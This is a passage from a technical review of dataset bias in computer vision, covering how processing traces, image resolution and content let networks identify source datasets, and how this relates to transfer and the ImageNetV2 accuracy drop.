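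In the last two cases, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. This makes sense if similar processing adds a small bonus to the similarity of any two pictures. When all the labelled pictures have the same setting, they either all get the bonus or all miss it, so their ranking barely changes. When the settings are random, correct and incorrect pictures are equally likely to get the bonus. A standard robustness test, which alters all the test pictures in the same way, would therefore miss most of the problem.

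The agreeing and conflicting cases are extreme. The researchers had to build a separate set of labelled pictures for each test picture, and few real collections would be so perfectly arranged. The results show that processing can outweigh content, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

In a second experiment, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given a picture from one type of camera, each encoder had to find the matching picture from the other type. Some encoders almost always succeeded when the wrong pictures also came from the other type. When the wrong pictures came from the same type as the given picture, the success rate fell below 85% for at least one of these encoders. Self-supervised encoders were again among the least affected. The two cameras can also differ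 visibly in colour and sharpness, so invisible traces may not be the only cause of the drop.

Compression can also change model rankings. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports tests of models that answer questions about images, using four JPEG settings whose differences are hard to see. The rankings shifted markedly when the models had to judge which marked point was closer to the camera. On MME, a benchmark that depends more on recognising content, only one pair of the nine models swapped places.

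### Classifying images from blank corners

Another way to look for invisible traces is to train a classifier on parts of the image that show nothing relevant. Lior Shamir, a computer scientist, has run such tests since 2008. On Data Science Central, Shamir describes applying face recognition programs to small, seemingly blank pieces of background from the corners of images in well-known face datasets. The programs could still identify the person, in some cases with 100% accuracy.

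*Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks* (Model and Shamir, 2015) extended the test to objects, using patches of 20 by 20 pixels and a classifier with hand-designed descriptors. Its clearest result comes from NEC Animals, which shows 60 objects against a standard background. The classifier identified the correct object 33.7% of the time from a blank patch in the bottom right corner, compared with 1.7% by chance. Its accuracy rose to 45.5% with a blank patch of 200 by 200 pixels.

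Model and Shamir suggest that this happens when photographers take all the pictures of one object in a single session. The lighting or sensor temperature may then change slightly before the next object. They recommend photographing the objects in random order, so that these conditions no longer indicate which object is in the picture.

Most of their other patches came from the centre of the image and were not blank. The classifier identified the object in 81.1% of patches from COIL-20, a set of 20 objects, but those patches show part of the object. For PASCAL, whose images come from many sources, accuracy was only 7.6%, compared with 5.3% by chance.

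They also trained the classifier to separate patches of cars from patches of animals in four datasets. It was right 63% to 73% of the time on new patches from the same dataset, but only 48% to 52% of the time on patches from another, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier had therefore learned something specific to one dataset, which could be a processing trace or could be content, such as the typical colour of the cars in one collection.

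Neural networks can also classify images from a blank corner alone. Dhar and Shamir (2021) tested this on images of faces, objects and medical conditions in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy of deep convolutional neural networks*. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports that a network identified the person from a blank corner of Yale Faces B images 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, its accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

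A network can classify the corners of images almost as accurately as the whole images. *Systematic biases in machine learning and their impact on astronomy research* (Shamir, 2023) reports this for a set of chest X-rays used to train programs to detect COVID-19. A network correctly classified 67% of the whole X-rays and 62% of corners that contained no part of the body, compared with 25% expected by chance. An accuracy of 67% on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a network can recognise the disease.

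Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, repeated the test on six datasets, training the VGG16 network on whole images and then separately on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the top left corner.

| Dataset | Corner | Chance, if classes are equal | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung CT scans | 44% | 25% | 70% |
| COIL-20 | 27.8% | 5% | 100% |
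| Natural Images | 27.6% | 14.3% | 85% |
| Yale Faces | 17.7% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet categories) | 17% | 10% | 59% |
| Caltech-20 | 12.7% | 5% | 36.6% |

Some of these corners are informative. One of Imagenette's categories is parachutes, so a patch of blue sky is a useful clue. The makers of COIL-20 removed the background from its pictures, so an empty corner would be black for every object. The 27.8% may therefore come from corners that include the edge of an object.

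Erukude and colleagues also looked for a test that works when a picture has no blank area. They applied a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine detail, and retrained the network. Accuracy on COIL-20's corners rose from 27.8% to 31.4%, while on Imagenette's it fell from 17% to 13%. They concluded that the transform brings out traces of the imaging process. But COIL-20 had 140 test images, so the rise is only five more correct answers and could easily be due to chance.

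Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 13 sets of cancer images, again with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Their most striking result is 93.4% accuracy on corners from DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, against a stated chance level of 50%. However, all four networks got exactly the same score on all four corners, which would happen if they always gave the more common answer, whatever the patch.

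The same problem affects a bowel tissue test that Okonoda and colleagues describe as balanced between the two answers. One network scored 81.4% on the corners, but its other published scores show that it labelled essentially every patch as cancer. The best network scored only about 1.5 points higher, so these patches revealed very little.

Their results on BreakHis, a set of breast tissue images, are harder to dismiss. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on small patches, compared with about 69% for always answering "cancer". But the patches show stained tissue, so their colour and texture may contain real signs of disease.

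## Is the high accuracy due to image resolution?

An image's native resolution is its pixel size before anyone resizes it for a network. Differences in native resolution probably contribute to the high accuracy, but networks can identify the collections fairly well without them. Liu and He's network still scored 78.4% on YCD when every image was only 64 by 64 pixels, which is too small to show most traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that networks rely mainly on those traces and that the collections differ much less in content than the accuracy suggests. They show experimentally that networks respond to image size, but they greatly understate the differences in content.

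### Accuracy on corrupted images

Liu and He considered whether their network was using differences in JPEG compression or in how the files store colours. To test this, they trained a new network for each of four kinds of corruption, which they applied to all the training and test images. The four were randomly changing each image's colours (colour jittering), adding random noise, blurring the image and lowering its resolution.

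| Corruption | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| colour jittering | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| noise | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| blur | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| low resolution | 78.4% (64 by 64 pixels) | 68.4% (32 by 32 pixels) |

The network scored 84.7% on the original images. All but one of the corruptions lowered its accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and Liu and He concluded that low-level signatures were not the main cause of the high accuracy.

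They also argued that the network "cannot directly exploit" native resolution, because they had resized each test image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cropped it to 224 by 224.

This argument is incomplete, because an image enlarged from 100 pixels still looks softer than one reduced from 640. Shrinking large images of different sizes can also leave different traces. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020), which describes networks that detect cropped photographs, reports that a network can easily distinguish small images that were originally 2,048 pixels wide from those that were originally 1,536, even if the resizing method varies at random.

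The test with 64-pixel images is better evidence because shrinking an image discards fine detail. Colour jittering barely affects sharpness, and blurring only weakens fine detail, so a network can learn to amplify what is left. If Liu and He shrank their test images after cropping them, the result was equivalent to reducing the whole picture to about 73 pixels on its shorter side. Even a file 100 pixels across has enough detail for a picture that small, so a network could no longer recognise enlarged thumbnails by their lack of detail. Yet accuracy fell by only 6.3 points.

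Shrinking the images could still leave some traces of their original size. JPEG's 8-pixel grid would be about 6 pixels wide in a file reduced from 100 pixels to 73, but less than one pixel wide in a file reduced from 640. Liu and He also don't specify how they shrank the images, and some methods turn fine detail into coarser patterns. The drop to 68.4% at 32 pixels is harder to interpret, because objects are also difficult to recognise at that size.

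To load images faster, Liu and He first shrank any image whose shorter side exceeded 500 pixels so that this side was 500 pixels. This removes much of the size difference between large and very large images, but they report that it had minimal effect on accuracy, which also suggests that resolution doesn't explain the high accuracy.

### Rebuilding the images with an autoencoder

Zeng and colleagues tried to remove low-level signatures with the variational autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This network encodes the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 image as 12,288 numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. Zeng and colleagues expected these numbers to capture what the picture shows and leave out traces of compression and resizing.

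A new network trained on the rebuilt images scored 77.4%, compared with 82.0% on the originals. Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that low-level signatures matter less than content. The result is weak evidence, though, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce the image it receives. If that image is blurry because someone enlarged a thumbnail, a good autoencoder will reproduce the blur. Zeng and colleagues could have checked whether such signatures survive by compressing the same pictures at two known settings and testing whether a classifier could still tell the settings apart after rebuilding.

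Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on generated images in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*. They gave four image generators the same prompts and had each produce images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A network then identified the generator of every test image correctly, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Differences in image size or requested subject could not explain this result.

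Peng and colleagues then corrupted the images and trained new networks on them, much as Liu and He had done. Accuracy was still 100% at 32 by 32 pixels, 99.2% at 8 by 8, and 84.7% at 2 by 2, where only four blocks of colour remain. It also stayed above 99% after an autoencoder rebuilt the images. A signature unrelated to the requested subject can therefore remain detectable after all of these operations.

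This result weakens the case that classifiers rely on content when they identify corrupted images, but it doesn't support an explanation based on size. Much of what survived the corruption was probably visible style. A classifier given only measurements of colour identified the generator 93.3% of the time, and captions showed that the generators tended to produce different backgrounds. Photographs from the web may also have fainter signatures than generated images.

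An experiment in Liu and He's appendix gives another reason for caution. The makers of ImageNetV2 tried to repeat the procedure used to collect ImageNet's validation images as closely as possible, and the two sets look very similar. Yet a network trained on just 8,000 images from each set could tell them apart 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and He present this as evidence that networks are sensitive to small differences, but they did not test whether those differences were in the pictures or in the files.

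### The evidence for image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou measured each image's size as the average of its height and width. YFCC's images are mostly similar in size, while DataComp's vary widely. DataComp has far more images of about 100 pixels than the other two collections, and CC has the most of about 640 pixels. Most of the images their networks misclassified had sizes common to several collections, as one would expect if the networks were using size.

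That pattern has other possible explanations. Most images may have such sizes, in which case most errors would too. Size can also correlate with content, since a 100-pixel file is more likely to be a product thumbnail than a holiday photograph. It would help to know how accurate a classifier is when given only each file's width and height, but Saleknia and Sabokrou don't report this. They write that naming the source becomes almost trivial once people can see the images' relative sizes, but their evidence is a figure with nine images from two collections, and they did not test the claim on people.

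They then ran three experiments on networks of different designs. The table gives the share of YCD images that each network classified correctly and the share of artificial textures that it assigned to a particular collection.

| | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| original images | 84.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| images resized in two steps | 70.9% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| resizing residuals | 88.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
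| 100-pixel textures assigned to DataComp | 80.8% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| 640-pixel textures assigned to CC | 51.0% | 49.3% | 57.1% |

For the texture experiment, they used a program to generate 1,000 meaningless patterns of 100 by 100 pixels and another 1,000 of 640 by 640. They gave these to networks trained on YCD. The networks assigned 746 to 831 of the small textures to DataComp, but only 226 to 260 of the large ones. They most often assigned the large ones to CC.

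This is their best evidence that networks respond to size. The answers changed with the size, so a preference for calling every meaningless pattern "DataComp" can't explain them. But invisible traces may not account for all of the change. If the program drew details of the same pixel width at both sizes, the small textures would look coarse after enlargement and the large ones would look fine. The experiment also can't show how much a network relies on size when an image contains something to recognise. A more direct test would be to shrink real photographs from CC to 100 pixels and count how many the network then attributes to DataComp.

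Zeng and colleagues' frequency tests, which Saleknia and Sabokrou don't discuss, add some support. In one test, a filter left only the finest diagonal patterns, in which a person would recognise practically nothing. A network classified these images more accurately than images from a milder filter that also kept slightly coarser patterns. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the finest patterns differ most between the collections and that the coarser ones had masked them. Resizing and compression strongly affect such fine patterns, so both processes are a likely source of low-level signatures.

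### What two-step resizing removes

In the second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224. This makes most images equally soft whatever their original size. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, which they attribute to the loss of resizing traces.

But halving the width and height also discards three quarters of the pixels, which removes details such as small lettering, distant faces and the texture of cloth. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the loss of these details and the loss of traces of the original image size. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have measured how much the same halving lowers accuracy on an ordinary task, such as recognising objects.

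Networks still reached accuracies between 68.4% and 71.6% after most of the differences in sharpness had gone. Even the lowest accuracy implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.52 between the treated collections. Traces other than sharpness could contribute to that distance, so it may not be purely a difference in content.

Liu and He's networks lost only 6.3 points at 64 pixels, even though that is a more severe reduction than 112 pixels. Nobody has tested the reason, but three differences between the studies could matter:

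- Liu and He trained on a million images per collection, while Saleknia and Sabokrou used 10,000. A network may learn to recognise softness from a few thousand examples but need many more to learn the subtler differences in subject matter.
- Liu and He's training images were random crops that covered varying portions of the picture, each resized to 224 pixels. Enlarging a small part of a big photograph makes it soft, so softness became a less reliable sign of a small file.
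- Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each whole image directly to a square. This squeezes any picture that isn't square, so that wheels in a wide photograph become tall ovals, and a network could learn the typical shape of each collection's files. Liu and He kept the proportions and cropped.

The squeezing may have strengthened low-level signatures in the experiments that measured them. Saleknia and Sabokrou mention aspect ratio (width divided by height) as a cue that networks might use if someone removed the traces of resolution. They did not test whether their networks were already using it.

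Liu and He's results with random cropping are also evidence against size being the main cue. With a million images per collection, cropping raised accuracy from 76.8% to 84.2%. Cropping makes softness a less reliable cue during training, so it should not have improved accuracy if the network relied mainly on softness. This evidence is only suggestive, because a crop from a 100-pixel file is still softer on average than one from a large photograph.

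### What the residuals contain

For the third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels, resized it back to its original dimensions, and took the difference between the result and the original:

residual = resized back(resized to 224 by 224) − original

Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the residual as the distortion introduced by resizing. Networks trained only on residuals scored between 88.5% and 89.4%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. They concluded that resizing introduces signals specific to each collection.

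The residual contains much more than such distortions. Shrinking a 640-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels removes its finest detail, and enlarging it again doesn't restore it. Subtracting one version from the other therefore leaves that detail, such as strands of hair, the edges of letters, sensor noise and compression marks. The residual of a large photograph resembles a drawing of its outlines, so a network could learn about both the picture and the file from it.

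Now suppose the original is 100 pixels wide. Resizing it to 224 enlarges it and loses almost nothing, so resizing it back gives nearly the same image, and the residual is almost blank. A network can use the blankness alone to detect that the original was small. Native resolution is therefore much easier to detect from the residual than from an ordinary resized image.

The residual is what resizing removed, so it consists mostly of information that a network doesn't receive when it classifies images of 224 by 224 pixels. High accuracy on residuals shows that the original files contain strong evidence of their source, but not that networks trained on resized images use that evidence.

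### Clustering instead of classifying

Saleknia and Sabokrou's wider objection is to training on dataset names at all. If researchers remove one low-level signature, they argue, the classifier will switch to another, which they call the "Whac-a-Mole Dilemma". They therefore propose a method that groups the images without using the names:

1. They run each image through DINOv2 and keep the resulting list of numbers.
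2. They use a program called UMAP to shorten each list to 20 numbers while trying to keep similar images close together.
3. They sort the images into as many groups as there are datasets with k-means clustering. This method starts with random centre points, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. They run it from 100 random starts.
4. They match each group with a different dataset in whichever way gives the most correct answers. The share of correct answers is the clustering accuracy.

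They also calculate the normalised mutual information (NMI) between the groups and the datasets:

NMI = 100 × 2I / (H₁ + H₂)

Here, I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing an image's group reduces uncertainty about its dataset. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the dataset names and the groups, which measure how uncertain each is before seeing the image. NMI is 0 if the groups give no information about the datasets and 100 if the two match perfectly.

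| Images | What the groups should match | Clustering accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YCD | 3 datasets | 46.95% | 6.6 |
| YCD, WIT and LAION | 5 datasets | 31.5% | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 81.8% | 88.7 |
| Stanford-40 | 40 kinds of action | 70.9% | 75.8 |
| MIT-67 | 67 kinds of indoor scene | 69.7% | 82.3 |

The method recovered objects, actions and scenes well but did only moderately better than guessing on the web collections. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used larger versions of DINOv2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 96.4% while accuracy on YCD fell slightly, to 46.0%. They conclude that the collections' content overlaps heavily and that a weak network did not cause the low score.

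Researchers tested whether clustering ignores low-level signatures by applying it to DataComp images and their super-resolution copies, which have more pixels but the same content. A version of DINOv2 partly retrained on the task distinguished copies from originals with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Even comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the frozen DINOv2's outputs gave 65.3%. Clustering gave 50.0%, with a normalized mutual information (NMI) of 0.

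So clustering did ignore this trace. Ramos and colleagues likewise found that traces of processing are faintest in encoders trained without labels, although the 65.3% shows that DINOv2 retains some. But clustering may have ignored the trace because it ignores most small differences, including real differences in content.

### What clustering can miss

K-means groups images by their most prominent differences, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of indoor and outdoor pictures. People appear in 80% of the first collection's pictures and 20% of the second's, both indoors and outdoors. If DINOv2's outputs differ most between indoor and outdoor scenes, k-means will form an indoor group and an outdoor group, with a clustering accuracy of 50% and an NMI of 0. Yet a classifier could reach 80% accuracy from content alone, by checking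 whether each picture contains people.

The super-resolution test can't expose this problem. Every picture appears in both the original and the enlarged set, so the two sets have the same mix of subjects, and clustering by subject would score close to 50%. The benchmarks can't expose it either, because each of their categories has a distinctive subject, while web collections contain most of the same subjects in different proportions. A fairer check would be to build collections with known differences in proportion, for example 60% dogs and 40% cats against the reverse, and see whether clustering detects them.

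Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated part of this objection. They reasoned that if three groups were too few to separate the relevant subjects, NMI should rise with more groups. NMI was 6.6 with three groups, between 6.3 and 6.5 with four to nine, and 7.4 with ten. They concluded that there was no finer structure to find.

However, mutual information can increase while NMI stays steady. The entropy of the groups grows with their number, which increases the denominator of the formula. If the groups are of roughly equal size, an NMI of 6.6 with three groups corresponds to about 0.10 bits of mutual information, and 7.4 with ten groups corresponds to about 0.18 bits. Identifying one of three equally common datasets takes 1.58 bits, so ten groups reveal little about the source, though much more than three groups do.

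The clustering score also depends on the method. Without UMAP, accuracy on YCD fell from 46.95% to 40.0% with the same images and DINOv2 outputs. Other clustering methods gave 44.5% and 47.1%. Like a weak classifier's accuracy, each figure is a lower bound on how well content could identify the source.

Zeng and colleagues' text classifier gives a higher bound. It identified the source from long captions 66.1% of the time, with no access to the pixels. By Fano's inequality, this accuracy is possible only if the captions contain at least 0.32 bits of information about the source, about three times what the three clusters contain. Unless the captions somehow carry strong traces of file processing, the collections differ in content far more than clustering suggests.

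The caption test also offers a way to handle classifiers that exploit every available cue. Researchers can keep the classifier but restrict its input, giving it no direct access to sharpness or compression.

### Which explanation fits best?

Liu and He have apparently not published a reply, and most of the objections above come from comparing the methods and results of these studies. The evidence is easier to reconcile if we distinguish the cues a network uses from those it could use instead. A strong cue can hide a weaker one, which a new classifier will learn once the strong cue is removed.

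The texture experiment shows that image size affects the predictions of networks trained on intact images. Liu and He's corruption tests, which use newly trained networks, show that high accuracy is possible without most traces of size. Both findings can be true because a network trained on intact images might identify many DataComp thumbnails by their softness, while another trained on 64-pixel images might identify them by their white backgrounds and single products.

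The captions make it very likely that content alone supports at least 66% accuracy on YCD. The 78.4% on 64-pixel images suggests a higher figure, but colour processing and compression may account for some of the increase. No experiment yet shows how much of the remaining accuracy, up to 84.7%, depends on native resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that an ordinary classifier's accuracy doesn't measure content, but their estimate that content supports only about 47%, close to the human volunteers' score, is almost certainly too low.

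Poor human performance doesn't show that the cues are invisible, because people can evidently overlook differences they are able to see. In Peng and colleagues' study, people choosing between two generators were right 62.6% of the time, and a one-sentence hint about what to look for raised this to 71.6%.

### A test that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to match the files before training. Researchers would record the width, height and compression settings of every original file, then select images so that each collection contributed the same number with each combination. For example, if they chose 500 YFCC images of 640 by 480 pixels at a particular JPEG quality, they would choose 500 such images each from CC and DataComp. They would then train a new network on some of the matched images and test it on the rest. The network could still detect an image's size and compression,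 but these would no longer help it name the collection.

Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images have already taken a similar approach. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) shows that these detectors learn from differences in compression and size between real and generated training images. It addresses this by restricting the compression quality and size of the training images.

Converting all the files to one format afterwards would be easier but not equivalent. As *Fake or JPEG?* points out, compressing a JPEG again changes it further, so recompressing two collections with different histories can leave different traces. Resizing the files to a common size also preserves differences in sharpness. Dack and Dai's chest X-rays all had the same size and compression when they reached the network, but traces of the original files may have remained.

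Repeated random resizing could provide an additional control. *Dissecting Image Crops* used it so that a network would recognise cropped photographs by their composition and not by their reduced size. The researchers resized each image three times to random dimensions, choosing randomly among five methods, before shrinking it for the network. As a check, they replaced cropping with resizing to the same dimensions, and the network's accuracy fell to chance (50%). The method suits large photographs, but it can't add missing detail to a 100-pixel thumbnail, so small files would still need to be matched by size.

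A matched test on YCD would need two comparisons. The first is with a classifier that receives only the files' dimensions and compression settings. It should do no better than guessing on the matched images, and its accuracy on unmatched images would show how well these properties alone identify an image's dataset. The second is with a network trained on an unmatched sample the same size as the matched set, because matching reduces the number of images and smaller training sets lower accuracy.

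If the network did nearly as well on matched images as on the unmatched sample, it would not need differences in native resolution and compression to reach high accuracy. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because matching also changes the mix of subjects. For example, it would remove all of DataComp's 100-pixel thumbnails, many of which may show products, because CC has no files that small. The researchers could check for this by running the caption test on both samples. If accuracy fell sharply on the images but hardly at all on the captions, the lost accuracy probably came from differences in resolution and compression.

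## Does an identifiable dataset make a model that transfers badly?

An identifiable dataset doesn't necessarily make a model that transfers badly. Models usually do worse on other datasets than on new images from their own, and classifiers can usually tell those datasets apart, but the two facts are only loosely connected. The loss in accuracy depends on whether the datasets differ in something the model uses, so a model can work well on a dataset that looks quite different from its own and lose accuracy on one that a classifier can hardly distinguish from it.

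### A limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do on a dataset it was not trained on. They call the training dataset the source and the other dataset the target. For any model h that gives one of two answers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

where the errors are shares of wrong answers on new images. When researchers estimate D from a finite sample, the bound has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

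D is the divergence between the datasets. Any two models of the type being trained disagree with each other on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions across all such pairs of models.

λ is the error of the best joint model, meaning the single model with the lowest total error on the two datasets. It is large when no model can do well on both, for instance because a label such as "saddle" means different things in each.

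The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*:

1. If h is wrong about a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of D, the models disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. If the models disagree about a source image, at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on the source is therefore at most the sum of their source errors.

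Adding these up gives the bound, and the two errors of h* make up λ.

D is closely related to the accuracy of a dataset classifier. Any two models divide images into those they agree on and those they disagree on, and this division can serve as a rule for guessing which dataset an image came from. With equal numbers of images from each dataset, D is 2 × accuracy − 1 for the best such rule. Ben-David and colleagues preferred D to total variation distance (TV) partly because TV also counts differences that could never cause a model of the given type to make a mistake. This advantage may be small for large neural networks, because they can represent so many rules that D could be almost as large as TV.

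A large D allows a loss but doesn't imply one, because the bound only sets a maximum. Suppose again that we split a dataset at random and hide a faint pattern in the pixels of one half. D could then be 1, and the bound would allow a car detector trained on one half to be wrong about every image in the other. But a detector that ignores the pattern would do equally well on both. Similarly, Saleknia and Sabokrou's enlarged copies of DataComp pictures were easy to tell from the originals, although they showed the same things.

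A small D doesn't guarantee good transfer either, because λ may be large. Calculating λ requires labels for the target, which dataset classification doesn't use.

### The 2011 tests on cars and people

Torralba and Efros tested transfer directly on cars and people, using the six datasets from their negative set experiment. Programs had to find the images that contained the object in the classification task, and the object's position in the detection task. They trained a separate program on each dataset and tested it on all six. The table gives the average precision, averaged over the six programs.

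| Task | Same dataset | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 |

Torralba and Efros note that a drop like the one for car classification would take a method from first place in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

Some models scored higher on other datasets than on the one they were trained on. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet but 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC. This is mostly because Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy, and the classifiers trained on them scored 99.6 and 78.4 on their own datasets. Comparing different models on the same test images is fairer. In 20 of the 24 such comparisons (six datasets and four tasks), the model trained on the test dataset scored highest. In the other four, it was less than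 two points behind the best model.

Torralba and Efros also estimated how much a training example from one dataset is worth on another, by comparing how many examples from each a detector needed to reach the same score. No example was worth more on another dataset than on its own. On PASCAL's test images, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

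These values also depend on the direction of transfer. One SUN09 car was worth 0.91 LabelMe cars on the LabelMe test set, but one LabelMe car was worth only 0.41 SUN09 cars on the SUN09 test set. A dataset classifier gives a single accuracy for the pair, which can't explain why one direction works better than the other.

The choice of object matters too: in Tommasi and colleagues' tests, training on toys worked for cars but not for cows.

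### Transfer between web-scale collections

The web-scale collections have no common set of object labels, so Liu and He tested transfer with tasks that don't need labels. For the main test they used MoCo v3, which trains a network to recognise that two altered views come from the same picture. The table gives the network's loss on new images (lower is better). The mixture has as many training images as each single collection, with a sixth drawn from each of the six.

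| Tested on | Trained on the same collection | Best other collection | Worst other collection | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.941 (ImageNet) | 2.332 (LAION) | 1.940 |
| CC | 1.759 | 1.891 (DataComp) | 2.202 (YFCC) | 1.841 |
| DataComp | 1.772 | 1.787 (LAION) | 2.668 (YFCC) | 1.822 |
| WIT | 1.742 | 2.012 (CC) | 2.236 (LAION) | 1.915 |
| LAION | 1.779 | 1.801 (DataComp) | 2.764 (YFCC) | 1.847 |
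| ImageNet | 1.742 | 1.970 (CC) | 2.097 (LAION) | 1.860 |

For each test collection, training on that same collection gave the lowest loss. The mixture had the best average over the six tests, at 1.871, followed by CC at 1.912. Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. But the mixture includes images from every test collection, so its average doesn't show how well a model trained on it would do on an unfamiliar one.

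Liu and He repeated the test with masked autoencoders, which fill in missing parts of pictures. The differences were much smaller, with losses on YFCC, for example, ranging from 0.419 to 0.429. On each collection, the model trained on it again had the lowest loss, except on DataComp's images, where the models trained on DataComp, LAION and the mixture tied at 0.306. The model trained on the mixture again had the lowest average loss, at 0.376.

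We can't tell from a higher loss on either task how much worse a network would be at recognising objects. But we can use the losses to roughly compare transfer with identifiability, because Liu and He also trained a dataset classifier on every trio of these collections. For each trio, we can calculate the average rise in MoCo loss when the network trains on one of the other two collections instead of the one it is tested on. The correlation between this rise and the classifier's accuracy is about 0.4, though this is only a rough estimate because the 20 trios share the same six collections.

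DataComp and LAION fit the expected pattern, since they are hard to tell apart and almost interchangeable for training. But the most identifiable trio, YFCC, CC and ImageNet, had a smaller average rise in loss than a less identifiable one. The classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on that trio, and the rise was 0.28. For YFCC, DataComp and LAION, accuracy was 72.1% and the rise was 0.49. The classifier confused DataComp with LAION, which lowered its accuracy, while poor transfer between YFCC and the other two raised the average loss. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so it can't measure further differences between collections that are already almost perfectly separable.

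### ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 is a useful test case because its makers tried to match the original ImageNet as closely as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether years of tuning programs on the same ImageNet test images had made the programs' scores misleading. They collected new Flickr pictures from a similar period and followed the original instructions for searching and labelling. Paid workers selected the pictures that showed a given object from grids of 48. Recht and colleagues then chose ten pictures for each of ImageNet's thousand categories.

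Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Newer models generally lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, but they should have lost more if tuning had caused the drop.

Liu and He's classifier could tell the two sets apart with 81.8% accuracy, but Recht and colleagues' other results make it doubtful that whatever it detected also caused the drop. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set from the same pool of pictures, using each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it as showing the object.

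| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| to match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| the ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The pictures in all three versions came from the same source, so any traces of file processing were probably about equally common in each. Yet the models' accuracy fell by almost 12 points on one version and rose by two on another. How clearly the pictures showed the object affected accuracy much more than where they came from.

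Recht and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, from a new version of it, using 1,600 images from each. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have done no better than chance. Even so, widely used object recognition networks were about eight percentage points less accurate on the new images. Recht and colleagues did not try to train a classifier to distinguish ImageNet from ImageNetV2.

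These two results are compatible. Suppose a model classifies 93% of one test set correctly and 85% of another. TV is the largest difference in how often any property occurs in the two sets, so the TV for images and labels together must be at least 0.08. At a TV of 0.08, the best possible dataset classifier would score only 54%, so an eight-point loss doesn't require datasets that are easy to tell apart. The networks may also have missed a larger difference because they had so few images to learn from.

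By the same calculation, a 12-point loss on ImageNetV2 requires only that a classifier can tell it apart from ImageNet with 56% accuracy, far below the 81.8% that Liu and He measured. Much of the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 may therefore have no effect on object recognition.

### Why accuracy fell on ImageNetV2

The version of ImageNetV2 with matched selection frequencies should have been about as easy as the original ImageNet. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had failed because the frequencies were noisy, with only about ten workers judging each picture.

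They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Suppose we flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that happen to land heads every time. These coins match the rigged ones in the measured frequency of heads, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

ImageNet's pictures had already passed a strict selection, while the new pool from Flickr probably contained more unclear pictures. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet picture. Using a simplified model of the process, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share n/(n + α + β) of the pictures in the finished set is as clear as ImageNet's, where n is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe the pool. The rest are only as clear as the unfiltered pool. With ten workers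 and α = β = 2, the shares are 71% and 29%.

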